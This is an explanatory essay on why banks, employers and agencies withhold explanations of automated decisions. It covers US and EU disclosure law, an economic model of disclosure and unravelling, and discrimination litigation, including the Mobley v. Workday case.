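# Why organisations withhold explanations of automated decisions

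## What counts as an explanation, and when the law requires one

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job, an insurance payout or a benefit. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, often learns little beyond the outcome. An organisation withholds an explanation when it could give one but stays silent, refuses, or gives an answer too vague to use. Critics tend to say that organisations fear an explanation might supply grounds for a lawsuit, help outsiders attack the model, or reveal discrimination. Organisations tend to say that they need to protect trade secrets and prevent fraud. Either account may be right in a given case, but the documents that would settle it seldom become public.

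A woman applies online for a car loan, and the lender refuses her within a minute. The lender could tell her that software scored her application. It could name the main reasons for the refusal, such as a short credit history and heavy card debt. It could add that she would have passed with $3,000 less card debt. That last statement is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Both the reasons and the counterfactual are individual explanations because they account for why one person received one decision.

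The lender could also tell her about the system as a whole: what data it uses, which features of an application count, how often it makes mistakes, and how its approval rates for groups like hers compare with the rest. This is system-level disclosure, and it provides different information from the reasons for an individual decision. Suppose the lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant could receive a letter listing the true reasons for her rejection and still not learn of the gap. Nor could she learn from the approval rates whether a credit bureau had mixed up her file with a stranger's. An organisation can provide either kind of information without the other. New York City's bias audit law, for instance, makes employers publish results by group but gives a rejected candidate no right to reasons.

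### Forms of withholding

Withholding can start with the lender never telling the applicant that it used software, so she doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The refusal letter may give no reasons, or a generic one, such as "does not meet our lending criteria", that would fit thousands of people. The lender may refuse to explain if she asks, and its lawyers may resist handing over documents if she sues.

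A company that never set up a way to explain its automated decisions withholds explanations by default, perhaps without anyone having chosen to. But someone has to decide to refuse a written request or oppose a demand in court, and the company usually states its grounds in a letter or filing. Evidence about motives therefore comes mostly from disputes, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of unexplained decisions.

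### Secrecy and technical opacity

Some explanations are missing because they are hard to produce. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and machine learning itself. In the third case, a model combines so many inputs that its calculations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

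How much the mathematics hinders explanation depends on the model. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each answer and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, describes this method in its official commentary on credit notices. If an applicant scored 12 points for length of credit history against an average of 30, and 22 for income against an average of 25, the lender would list credit history first in her letter.

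A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no such column of points, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The lender then needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision without examining the model's internal workings. A simple method changes one input, reruns the model and records how far the score moves. The result is approximate, and two methods can rank the reasons differently.

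An organisation that uses a complex model can usually give some explanation of its decisions, and it chose to use that model. The case is harder when an outside vendor supplies the software and does not disclose the details. A lender may then be telling the truth when it says it cannot explain a decision, although it agreed to the vendor's contract. The applicant cannot tell whether the lender is unable or unwilling to explain.

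### Discrimination claims and discovery

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which a lender or employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The claimant has to prove that the trait played a part in the decision. The organisation's stated reasons matter because a claimant who can show that they were false has some evidence that they were a cover for discrimination.

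Disparate impact arises when a rule or system that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, and it requires no proof of intent. In US employment law, the claimant identifies the practice and shows the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Most of the evidence is statistical, and the employer usually holds the data.

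For credit, this second kind of claim is now in doubt. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, cautions that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading. A lender whose approval rates differ widely between groups therefore faces less risk from its federal regulator than it did a year ago, but its risk in court is uncertain.

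Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. These can include training data, internal tests and emails, if they are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. A claimant generally has to set out a plausible claim before discovery, which is difficult if she does not know why she was refused.

### Federal duties in the United States

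US lenders have had to explain refusals to applicants since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the required contents. The notice must include names, addresses, a statement of the anti-discrimination rule, and either the specific reasons for the refusal or a statement that the applicant can get them by asking within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

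Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. Citing internal policies or telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether hers was too short. The rule also does not require the lender to mention software, offer a counterfactual or disclose approval rates by group.

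The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when the refusal is based wholly or partly on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The Bureau's 2026 rule on Regulation B did not change any of this. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists three major changes in that rule, which concern disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

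US employers have no general federal duty to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. The main exception comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer that intends to reject someone because of an outside agency's background report to first give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. She may be able to guess the reason from the report, but the employer need not state it. Most employers who give no explanation are therefore breaking no law, and their silence is weak evidence that they have something to hide. A firm may say nothing because it fears a lawsuit, or because it has never had a reason to write letters explaining its rejections.

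### European rights

In the European Union, the broadest duty to explain automated decisions comes from data protection law, not from a separate credit-notice rule like the American one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still take such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, they must let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such a decision took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences.

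Lawyers disagreed for years over whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision meant an explanation of one person's decision or only a general description of the system. In February 2025, in a dispute over a credit check and trade secrets, the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the individual. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The main limit is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision falls outside it if a human genuinely weighs the software's output. The Court had already narrowed that limit in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

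Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, such as a tool for credit scoring, recruitment or public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. It entitles the person affected to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026.

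It is less clear whether Article 86 has been delayed. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, links that delay to wider concern about over-regulation. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay would postpone the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not clearly apply to it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains the rules for classifying them. A refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 in December 2026, and the GDPR is a safer basis for seeking an explanation.

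### State rules that start in 2027

California, Colorado and Connecticut have each adopted duties that go beyond federal law, and in all three the practical start date falls in 2027.

The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) brought the state privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions into effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The rules cover significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (2025). Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists what a business must disclose on request: why it uses the technology, information about its logic, the outcome for that consumer,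 and whether a human took part. That could come close to an individual explanation. But the rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, and California's privacy act exempts personal information already governed by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank holds about a borrower.

Under a second California law, signed on 30 September 2026, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must say so in writing and confirm that a human corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of her own data that the software used. These provisions, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), apply from 1 July 2027 and do not cover hiring. Legislators also trimmed the bill. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have given workers a copy of twelve months of their data and let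 them sue for damages.

Connecticut's law covers hiring as well as existing employees, but it requires employers to disclose information before the decision. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), employers who deploy a decision tool on or after 1 October 2027 must give written notice of the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds and sources of personal data it will process, and how it will assess that data. The act's employment sections do not require employers to give reasons after a rejection. An employer can withhold trade secrets if it notifies the applicant that it is doing so and on what basis.

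Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature replaced it weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in lending, employment, housing, insurance, education, healthcare and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and healthcare bodies. Its threshold is lower than that of California's rules, because the software's output need only be a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

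That list does not expressly include the main reasons for a decision. The same statute lets a refused consumer request human review, where commercially reasonable, by someone with enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. An organisation may therefore have to give those factors to its own reviewer without clearly owing them to the person it refused. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the content of the disclosures, and these could narrow the gap. The gap matters less for the car-loan applicant, because she would get her reasons from the federal notice and learn about the software from the state notice, and the lender can combine the two. It matters more for a job applicant in Colorado, who has no such federal notice.

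Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the start date.

Neither Colorado's statute nor the employment sections of Connecticut's give the person refused a new right to sue over a missing explanation. Both leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Until 2030, an organisation in Colorado generally gets 60 days to fix a curable breach before facing action, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. Colorado legislators gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post.

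## How a firm weighs explaining against silence

A firm that is free to explain its decisions or not can compare what each course would cost it over a year. If it looks only at its own costs, it will withhold explanations when:

> expected claims if it explains + cost of explaining − benefits of explaining
> **is greater than**
> expected claims if it stays silent + (chance of being caught × penalty)

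Expected claims are the number of lawsuits and formal complaints the firm expects, multiplied by the average cost of each, including legal fees and settlements. They appear on both sides of the comparison because people also sue firms that stay silent. A claimant might find new grounds in an explanation, or it might persuade her that she has no case. The cost of explaining covers software, staff time and legal review of the letters. The benefits include only the firm's own gains, such as keeping a good customer it would otherwise have lost because of a mistake in her file.

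The last term matters only where the law requires an explanation. It is zero for most US employers, who don't have to give rejected applicants reasons. Where the law does require an explanation, the penalty includes the fine, the expense of reopening old decisions and any business lost to bad publicity.

Companies rarely publish calculations of this kind. The comparison describes an incentive, and a firm may stay silent without ever having worked it out.

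### A worked example

A hypothetical lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year and sends them all the same uninformative letter, although the law requires it to give reasons. Two of them bring claims, which cost the lender an average of $50,000 each. The lender also faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $500,000 penalty, which adds $5,000 to its expected annual costs.

The lender's managers believe that if it gave proper reasons, five people would bring claims instead of two. The letters would cost $30,000. Some applicants would spot errors in their files, and the lender would make $60,000 on loans it had wrongly refused. The last column of the table shows the figures for the same lender if explanations reduced claims to one.

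| | Silence | Explaining, 5 claims | Explaining, 1 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims at $50,000 each | $100,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of explaining | 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Gain from corrected errors | 0 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Expected penalty | $5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $105,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 |

If the managers are right about the five claims, silence saves the lender $115,000 a year. A regulator could remove that saving by catching more offenders, but the chance of being caught would have to rise from 1 per cent to 24 per cent. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be $12 million. Real penalties can be much smaller. New York City, for example, fines employers at most $1,500 for each violation of its bias audit law, though violations can add up day by day.

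The number of claims matters far more. One extra claim costs this lender as much as a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of being caught. If explanations left the number of claims at two, explaining would cost $70,000 and silence would cost more. The two options cost the same if explanations raise the number to 2.7, so the decision depends on whether 10,000 informative letters would provoke even one more lawsuit than 10,000 uninformative ones. A later section covers the evidence on this.

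The lender is badly placed to answer the question because it has only ever tried silence. It knows what silence leads to but has to guess what would happen if it explained its decisions. Its lawyers will probably remember a case in which a claimant quoted a company's own letter in court, but they have no file on applicants who read the reasons, accepted them and did not sue.

Rare, very large cases can increase the cost difference between explaining and silence, but they don't determine which choice is better. Suppose one claim in 200 grows into a class action that costs an extra $5 million. The average claim then costs $75,000 instead of $50,000. If explaining leads to five claims, the advantage of silence grows from $115,000 to $190,000. If explaining leads to one claim, the advantage of explaining grows from $85,000 to $110,000.

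The answer can also depend on which department decides. The lending department receives the $60,000 from corrected errors, while the legal department may pay for the letters and the lawsuits. If claims stayed at two, explaining would raise the legal department's costs from $105,000 to $130,000, so it would advise silence, although the company as a whole would be $35,000 better off explaining.

### Costs to the firm, benefits to everyone else

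A firm that correctly weighs its own gains and losses may still stay silent when an explanation would do more good than harm overall. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain this with an idea from economics. A principal, such as a homeowner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal cannot see. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the agencies and companies that make decisions about people as its agents.

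In their account, the agent's interests first diverge from the public's when it designs the system. A lender cannot know in advance whether someone will repay, so it relies on a stand-in such as a credit score. A cheaper stand-in may lead to more mistakes, and the people wrongly refused bear much of the harm. The agent may also focus on avoiding the mistakes that others will notice. A court system, for instance, hears much more about released defendants who reoffend than about those it detained unnecessarily.

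Disclosing such choices would expose the firm to legal liability and damage its reputation. The firm would also lose some freedom to decide as it likes, and competitors may learn from what it reveals. The public would get most of the benefit, because people could contest mistakes and firms would have a reason to build better systems. Cofone and Strandburg stress that this conflict of interest can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. They also expect firms to exaggerate the risks of disclosure, and they propose a test for claims of secrecy, covered in the later discussion of trade secrets.

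Suppose the invented lender's $60,000 gain comes from 60 applicants it had wrongly refused, at $1,000 profit each. If each applicant saves $3,000 by not having to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, together they gain $180,000. The lender's comparison leaves out this gain, although it is larger than the $115,000 the lender saves by staying silent. Part of that $115,000 is also compensation that applicants would have received.

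Some organisations lose money when they correct a mistake. A lender that reverses a wrongful refusal gains a customer, but a health insurer has to pay for the treatment, and a benefits agency has to pay the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg note that a favourable decision can be costly to whoever must then provide the service. For these organisations, the "benefits of explaining" are negative, so they have a reason to withhold explanations even if nobody ever sues.

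The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a private company is the public's agent. A bank's managers would say that they work for its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws against discrimination, and other consumer protections, give companies public duties when they decide on jobs, housing or credit, though they concede that how far those duties should extend is contentious. A sceptic could drop the language of agency and say that the firm's silence harms other people, as pollution does. Cofone and Strandburg think this would leave out the important fact that the firm also controls the information that would show how much harm it does.

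This argument is about incentives and does not show why any particular company kept quiet. It gives regulators a reason not to leave the decision to the firm, since a firm could weigh its own costs honestly and still withhold too much.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Organisations do sometimes explain their models, often at considerable expense. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing from the explanation. Engineers debugging a model want to know why it fails, and a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand its output. In an adversarial setting, the giver and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. The paper's example is a bank that has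 refused a loan to a customer who wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory.

The bank expects the applicant to use whatever it says against it. It therefore has no incentive to show her how the system really works, and some incentive to give her an account that she cannot contest. So the bank may study its model closely for its own purposes and tell applicants almost nothing. If a law forces it to explain, the same interests will influence what it says. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations leave it wide discretion, because different methods can give different accounts of the same decision. The bank therefore has a third option besides explaining truthfully and staying silent, which is to give an explanation chosen to be harmless.

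Most refusals are probably less adversarial than that example. A lender makes money by lending to people who repay, so if a credit bureau has mixed up an applicant's file with a stranger's, both she and the lender gain when she finds out. But the lender has to settle its policy before it knows who will read the letters. The same sentence about credit history might lead one applicant to correct her file and another to call a lawyer. A lender that worries mainly about the second applicant will write to both as if they were opponents.

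### The objection that silence looks bad

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that firms can gain by keeping quiet. If people assume that a silent firm has something to hide, any firm with a decent record will want to publish it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box could hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the true number.

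Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the salesman withholds only unfavourable facts, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose 2 per cent of lender A's refusals are mistakes, 10 per cent of B's, 12 per cent of C's and 14 per cent of D's. People choosing where to apply know the four figures but not which lender each belongs to. They prefer a lender that is less likely to refuse them by mistake.

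1. All four stay silent. Applicants assume the average, 9.5 per cent, for each. Lender A looks much worse than it is, so it publishes its figure.
2. Applicants now know that a silent lender is B, C or D, whose average is 12 per cent. Lender B, at 10, does better to publish.
3. Only C and D remain, with an average of 13 per cent. Lender C, at 12, publishes.
4. Lender D is the only one left. Applicants know that its figure is 14 per cent, whether it publishes or not.

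No law required any lender to disclose. Lender A published because being judged by the average made it look worse than it was. Once A had published, silence made the other three look worse than before, so B published, and then C did for the same reason. If this happened in practice, only the firms with the worst records would still withhold explanations, and they would gain nothing by it.

### Why unravelling stalls for rejected applicants

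The result holds only if the audience knows that the firm has the information and can check what the firm says. People's suspicion must also hurt the firm, for instance because they can go elsewhere, and disclosure must be free. Each of these conditions is doubtful when the audience is people an automated system has turned down.

#### Knowing that there is something to disclose

Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, but an applicant who does not know that software scored her cannot draw conclusions from the lender's silence about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist some of whose customers have never thought about a possible defect in its product. The larger that group is, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because it has little reason to raise a problem with people who were not worried about it. A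 lender that published its error rate would similarly tell many applicants for the first time that its system makes errors.

Even a suspicious audience may not know whether the firm has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers would withhold facts whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain the version of Dye's answer that later economists built on. In this version, a manager may lack the information and, if so, cannot prove it. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding bad news, so their estimate falls between what they would assume in each case.

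The lenders example shows how this protects a firm with a bad record. Suppose there are 80 lenders, 20 at each of the four error rates, and half of each group have never measured their own rate. The 40 that have not measured must stay silent, and their average error rate is 9.5 per cent. Among the 40 that have, the ten at 2 per cent and the ten at 10 per cent publish, while the 20 at 12 and 14 per cent stay silent. Applicants who reason correctly will put the average for all 60 silent lenders at about 10.7 per cent. That is lower than the true rates of the 20 that are hiding theirs, so those lenders have no reason to publish, and unravelling stops.

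A firm can claim ignorance more believably about some kinds of information than others. A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can obviously find out why it refused someone, so ignorance is a poor excuse for giving no reasons. It is much harder for an outsider to know whether the lender has ever compared its error rates for different ethnic groups. The lender also has a reason not to measure them, since truthfully saying "we don't know" is safer than having a bad result.

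#### Checking what the firm discloses

Grossman limits his argument to statements that someone can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes claims too vague to verify, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A loan applicant can check only part of a lender's explanation. If the lender says her credit history was too short, she can find out how long it is, but she would need access to the model to confirm that this was why the lender rejected her. She would also need the lender's data to check a published error rate.

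Grossman's solution for qualities that are hard to verify is a warranty. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which anyone can observe. A maker of bad cars could not afford the same promise. A lender has no obvious equivalent for its refusals. It sees its mistake when someone it approved defaults, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing later reveals the error because that person never got the loan.

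In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can absorb only a few of many facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A refused applicant who gets a short list of reasons is in a similar position, except that the firm would choose the reasons least useful to the applicant in a dispute.

#### Going elsewhere

Unravelling depends on buyers' suspicion costing the seller money, and it does not require competition. Grossman focuses mainly on a monopolist, who discloses because suspicious buyers would otherwise pay less or refuse to buy.

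A lender that rejects an applicant has already decided that it does not want her business, so it loses no sale if she thinks badly of it. An employer with 300 applicants for one post can still fill it if the 299 it rejects are suspicious of it. Someone who has lost a state benefit cannot claim it from another agency. People who have yet to apply can go elsewhere, but they may care more about the interest rate or the salary than about how the organisation treats those it turns down.

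Her suspicion can still cost the firm money if she sues, complains to a regulator or talks to a journalist. The comparison already includes those risks, as claims against a silent firm and the chance of being caught. In the invented example they come to $105,000, which was not enough to make the lender explain.

#### The price of disclosure

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when disclosure has a price. Smith gives a simplified version. A firm discloses only if the improvement in how others value it is larger than the cost, *c*. The firm that is just indifferent has a quality *T* such that:

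> *T* − *c* = the average quality of all firms below *T*

If *c* is zero, no firm above the bottom can satisfy this condition, because the average of the firms below any point is lower than that point. So unravelling continues to the end. If *c* is positive, unravelling can stop partway, and every firm below *T* stays silent.

For the original four lenders, suppose each percentage point on the error rate that applicants attribute to a lender costs it $20,000 a year in lost business, and that publishing costs $70,000. Lender A still publishes, because cutting its apparent rate from 9.5 to 2 per cent saves it $150,000. Lender B stays silent, along with C and D, because cutting its apparent rate from 12 to 10 per cent would save it only $40,000. Anyone who assumed that every silent lender had the worst error rate would now be wrong about B and C.

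Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every firm the same amount, which Smith notes is a common criticism. But much of the cost of explaining may come from lawsuits, and a lender with a bad record probably has more to fear from them than one with a good record. If publishing is cheap for good lenders and expensive for bad ones, more of the good ones will publish, and an applicant could reasonably be more suspicious of a silent lender than the four-lender example suggests. She still couldn't be sure, because some lenders with nothing to hide would find the letters and legal review too expensive.

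The theory is imperfect even in the financial markets where economists most often apply it. Smith points out that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that one reason is that they fear being sued if they don't disclose it promptly. But a rejected job applicant in the United States usually has no comparable claim against an employer for saying nothing, so the employer's fear of litigation is mainly a reason to stay silent.

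## Explanations as grounds for a lawsuit

An employer or lender that stays silent because it fears a lawsuit is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. To start a lawsuit, a rejected applicant must set out facts that make discrimination plausible. If nobody gives her reasons, she has little to set out.
2. Any reason the firm does give could turn out to be false, contradict a later one, or be unlawful in itself.
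3. If one model scored thousands of people, others can join her claim.
4. Once the claim is under way, her lawyers can demand the firm's documents and data.

Group claims and demands for documents make a lawsuit more expensive whether or not the firm explained its decision. That expense gives the firm more reason to avoid a first claim, but withholding an explanation helps only if it makes that claim harder to bring or win.

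### Suing without reasons

A US federal court takes the facts alleged in a complaint as true when it decides whether the complaint is plausible. The claimant doesn't need proof at this stage, but she needs more than an assertion that the firm discriminated.

Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows how far an applicant can take a lawsuit without an explanation. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and every employer turned him down.

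Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court found that his own experience did not establish a broad disparity and that he had left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". A firm that withholds explanations to avoid lawsuits would expect this result, because Mobley could hardly identify the tool or employer at fault when nobody had told him how the decisions were made.

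Mobley added detail and tried again. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims over race, age and disability go ahead. Mobley still had no reasons from any employer, so he relied on the pattern and timing of the rejections. He had applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that nobody had read his application. Hewlett Packard, where he was a contractor, had rejected him for a post whose requirements matched the work he was already doing.

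Mobley also quoted Workday's website, where the company told employers that its software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Rejected applicants may hear nothing about a screening tool, but the vendor has to describe it to potential customers, and anyone can read the advertising.

Lin relied heavily on the number of rejections, contrasting Mobley with a man who had sued Uber over his own termination and whose case the court had described as "a single data point". If a qualified applicant has a 10 per cent chance of passing each employer's first screening, one rejection means little, because it happens nine times in ten. But if the employers decide independently, 100 rejections in a row would happen by chance to only about one such applicant in 38,000 (0.9 to the power of 100). Such a run can make a claim of discrimination plausible. It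 does not prove discrimination, because a badly written CV would also fail everywhere, and a platform with millions of users will have some very unlucky ones.

Silence therefore protects a firm better against someone it has refused once than against someone with a long record of refusals. In Mobley's case, the employers' silence may have helped him. If they had told him that he lacked a certificate or that an internal candidate got the job, Workday could have pointed to a hundred ordinary explanations. Without such explanations, Workday was the most visible thing the rejections had in common. This is an inference, and nobody knows whether reasons would have satisfied him.

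The applicant for a car loan is entitled to reasons, but they won't show how the lender treated similar applicants of another race. She would often need that information to claim intentional discrimination, so an accurate refusal letter may give her much less evidence for a lawsuit than the lender fears.

### False and shifting reasons

When an applicant has no direct evidence that an employer meant to discriminate, courts usually follow the three steps set out in the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant must first show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer must then state a lawful reason for rejecting her. Finally, she can try to show that this reason is a pretext that hides the real one.

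In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve the employer's explanation may infer discrimination from its falsity and the plaintiff's initial evidence together. They may instead decide that the employer lied to hide something else, such as a favour to a friend.

An applicant can challenge an employer's reason for rejecting her by showing that the employer has changed it. Suppose the employer first tells her by email that another candidate had more experience. When she complains to the federal employment regulator, the employer replies that she did badly in an online assessment. In court, its managers testify that they had cancelled the post. Jurors might believe any one of these reasons alone, but they will want to know why the employer kept changing its account. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that offering different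 justifications at different times is itself evidence of pretext. An employer can normally add detail to its original reason without creating such evidence.

An employer that gave no reason at the time has no earlier statement to contradict, and its lawyers can study the records before it commits itself to an account. But it must still state a reason once the case reaches the second step, and the delay can count against it. In the Sears case, the court added that jurors could treat a late justification as something the company had thought up afterwards.

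Automated decisions make employers more likely to give inconsistent explanations by accident. Suppose an employer uses one post-hoc method to explain a rejection in its letter to an applicant, and its expert witness uses another two years later. The employer cites a gap in her employment, while the expert cites missing skills. Nobody has lied, but her lawyer can present this as a change of story. Courts often ask whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, which is hard to answer if no one at the company knew why the model gave her a low score. The employer can reduce this risk by keeping the model version, the applicant's data and the original explanation.

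Pretext matters mainly in claims of intentional discrimination, and it has played little part in Mobley's case. Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a disparity would not be enough. She said he could ask to restore those claims if discovery produced evidence of intent. His disparate impact claims do not require him to show that anyone gave a false reason.

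Pretext could become more important in lending. If courts accept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 view that the federal credit law does not cover disparate impact, borrowers will have to rely on claims of intentional discrimination. Giving a reason it could not defend would then be riskier for a lender, but the lender could not lawfully refuse to give reasons.

### One model and thousands of applicants

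The federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims sue together in a collective action, which each person must sign up to join. A class action can cover everyone in a defined group without their signing up. Both are easier to justify when the same system assessed everyone.

By 2025, four other applicants over 40 had joined Mobley. Each said they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and been rejected almost every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which Lin issued on 16 May, let them invite others to join the age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI must also have rejected the person automatically or passed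 its result to the employer.

Workday objected that its customers choose whether to switch on the AI features, that the effects would differ between employers, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the applicants shared one central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40. She applied a lenient standard, and the only immediate consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Workday could challenge the collective again after discovery.

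Workday also argued that it made no recommendations, so the proposed collective had no members. In response, Lin cited the company's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and its lawyers' explanation in discovery that a feature called Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job and grades the match from "strong" to "low". A company's statements to its customers can therefore undermine its position in court even if it has told applicants nothing.

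Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join the case. Lin noted that this estimate ignored the limits in her definition, and said that a large number of alleged victims was no reason to keep them uninformed.

In November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add three more named applicants and claims of sex discrimination. In March 2026, according to the trade news site HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants.

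On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. According to Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct in California, even if the applicant lived elsewhere. She rejected two late additions, a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to make them.

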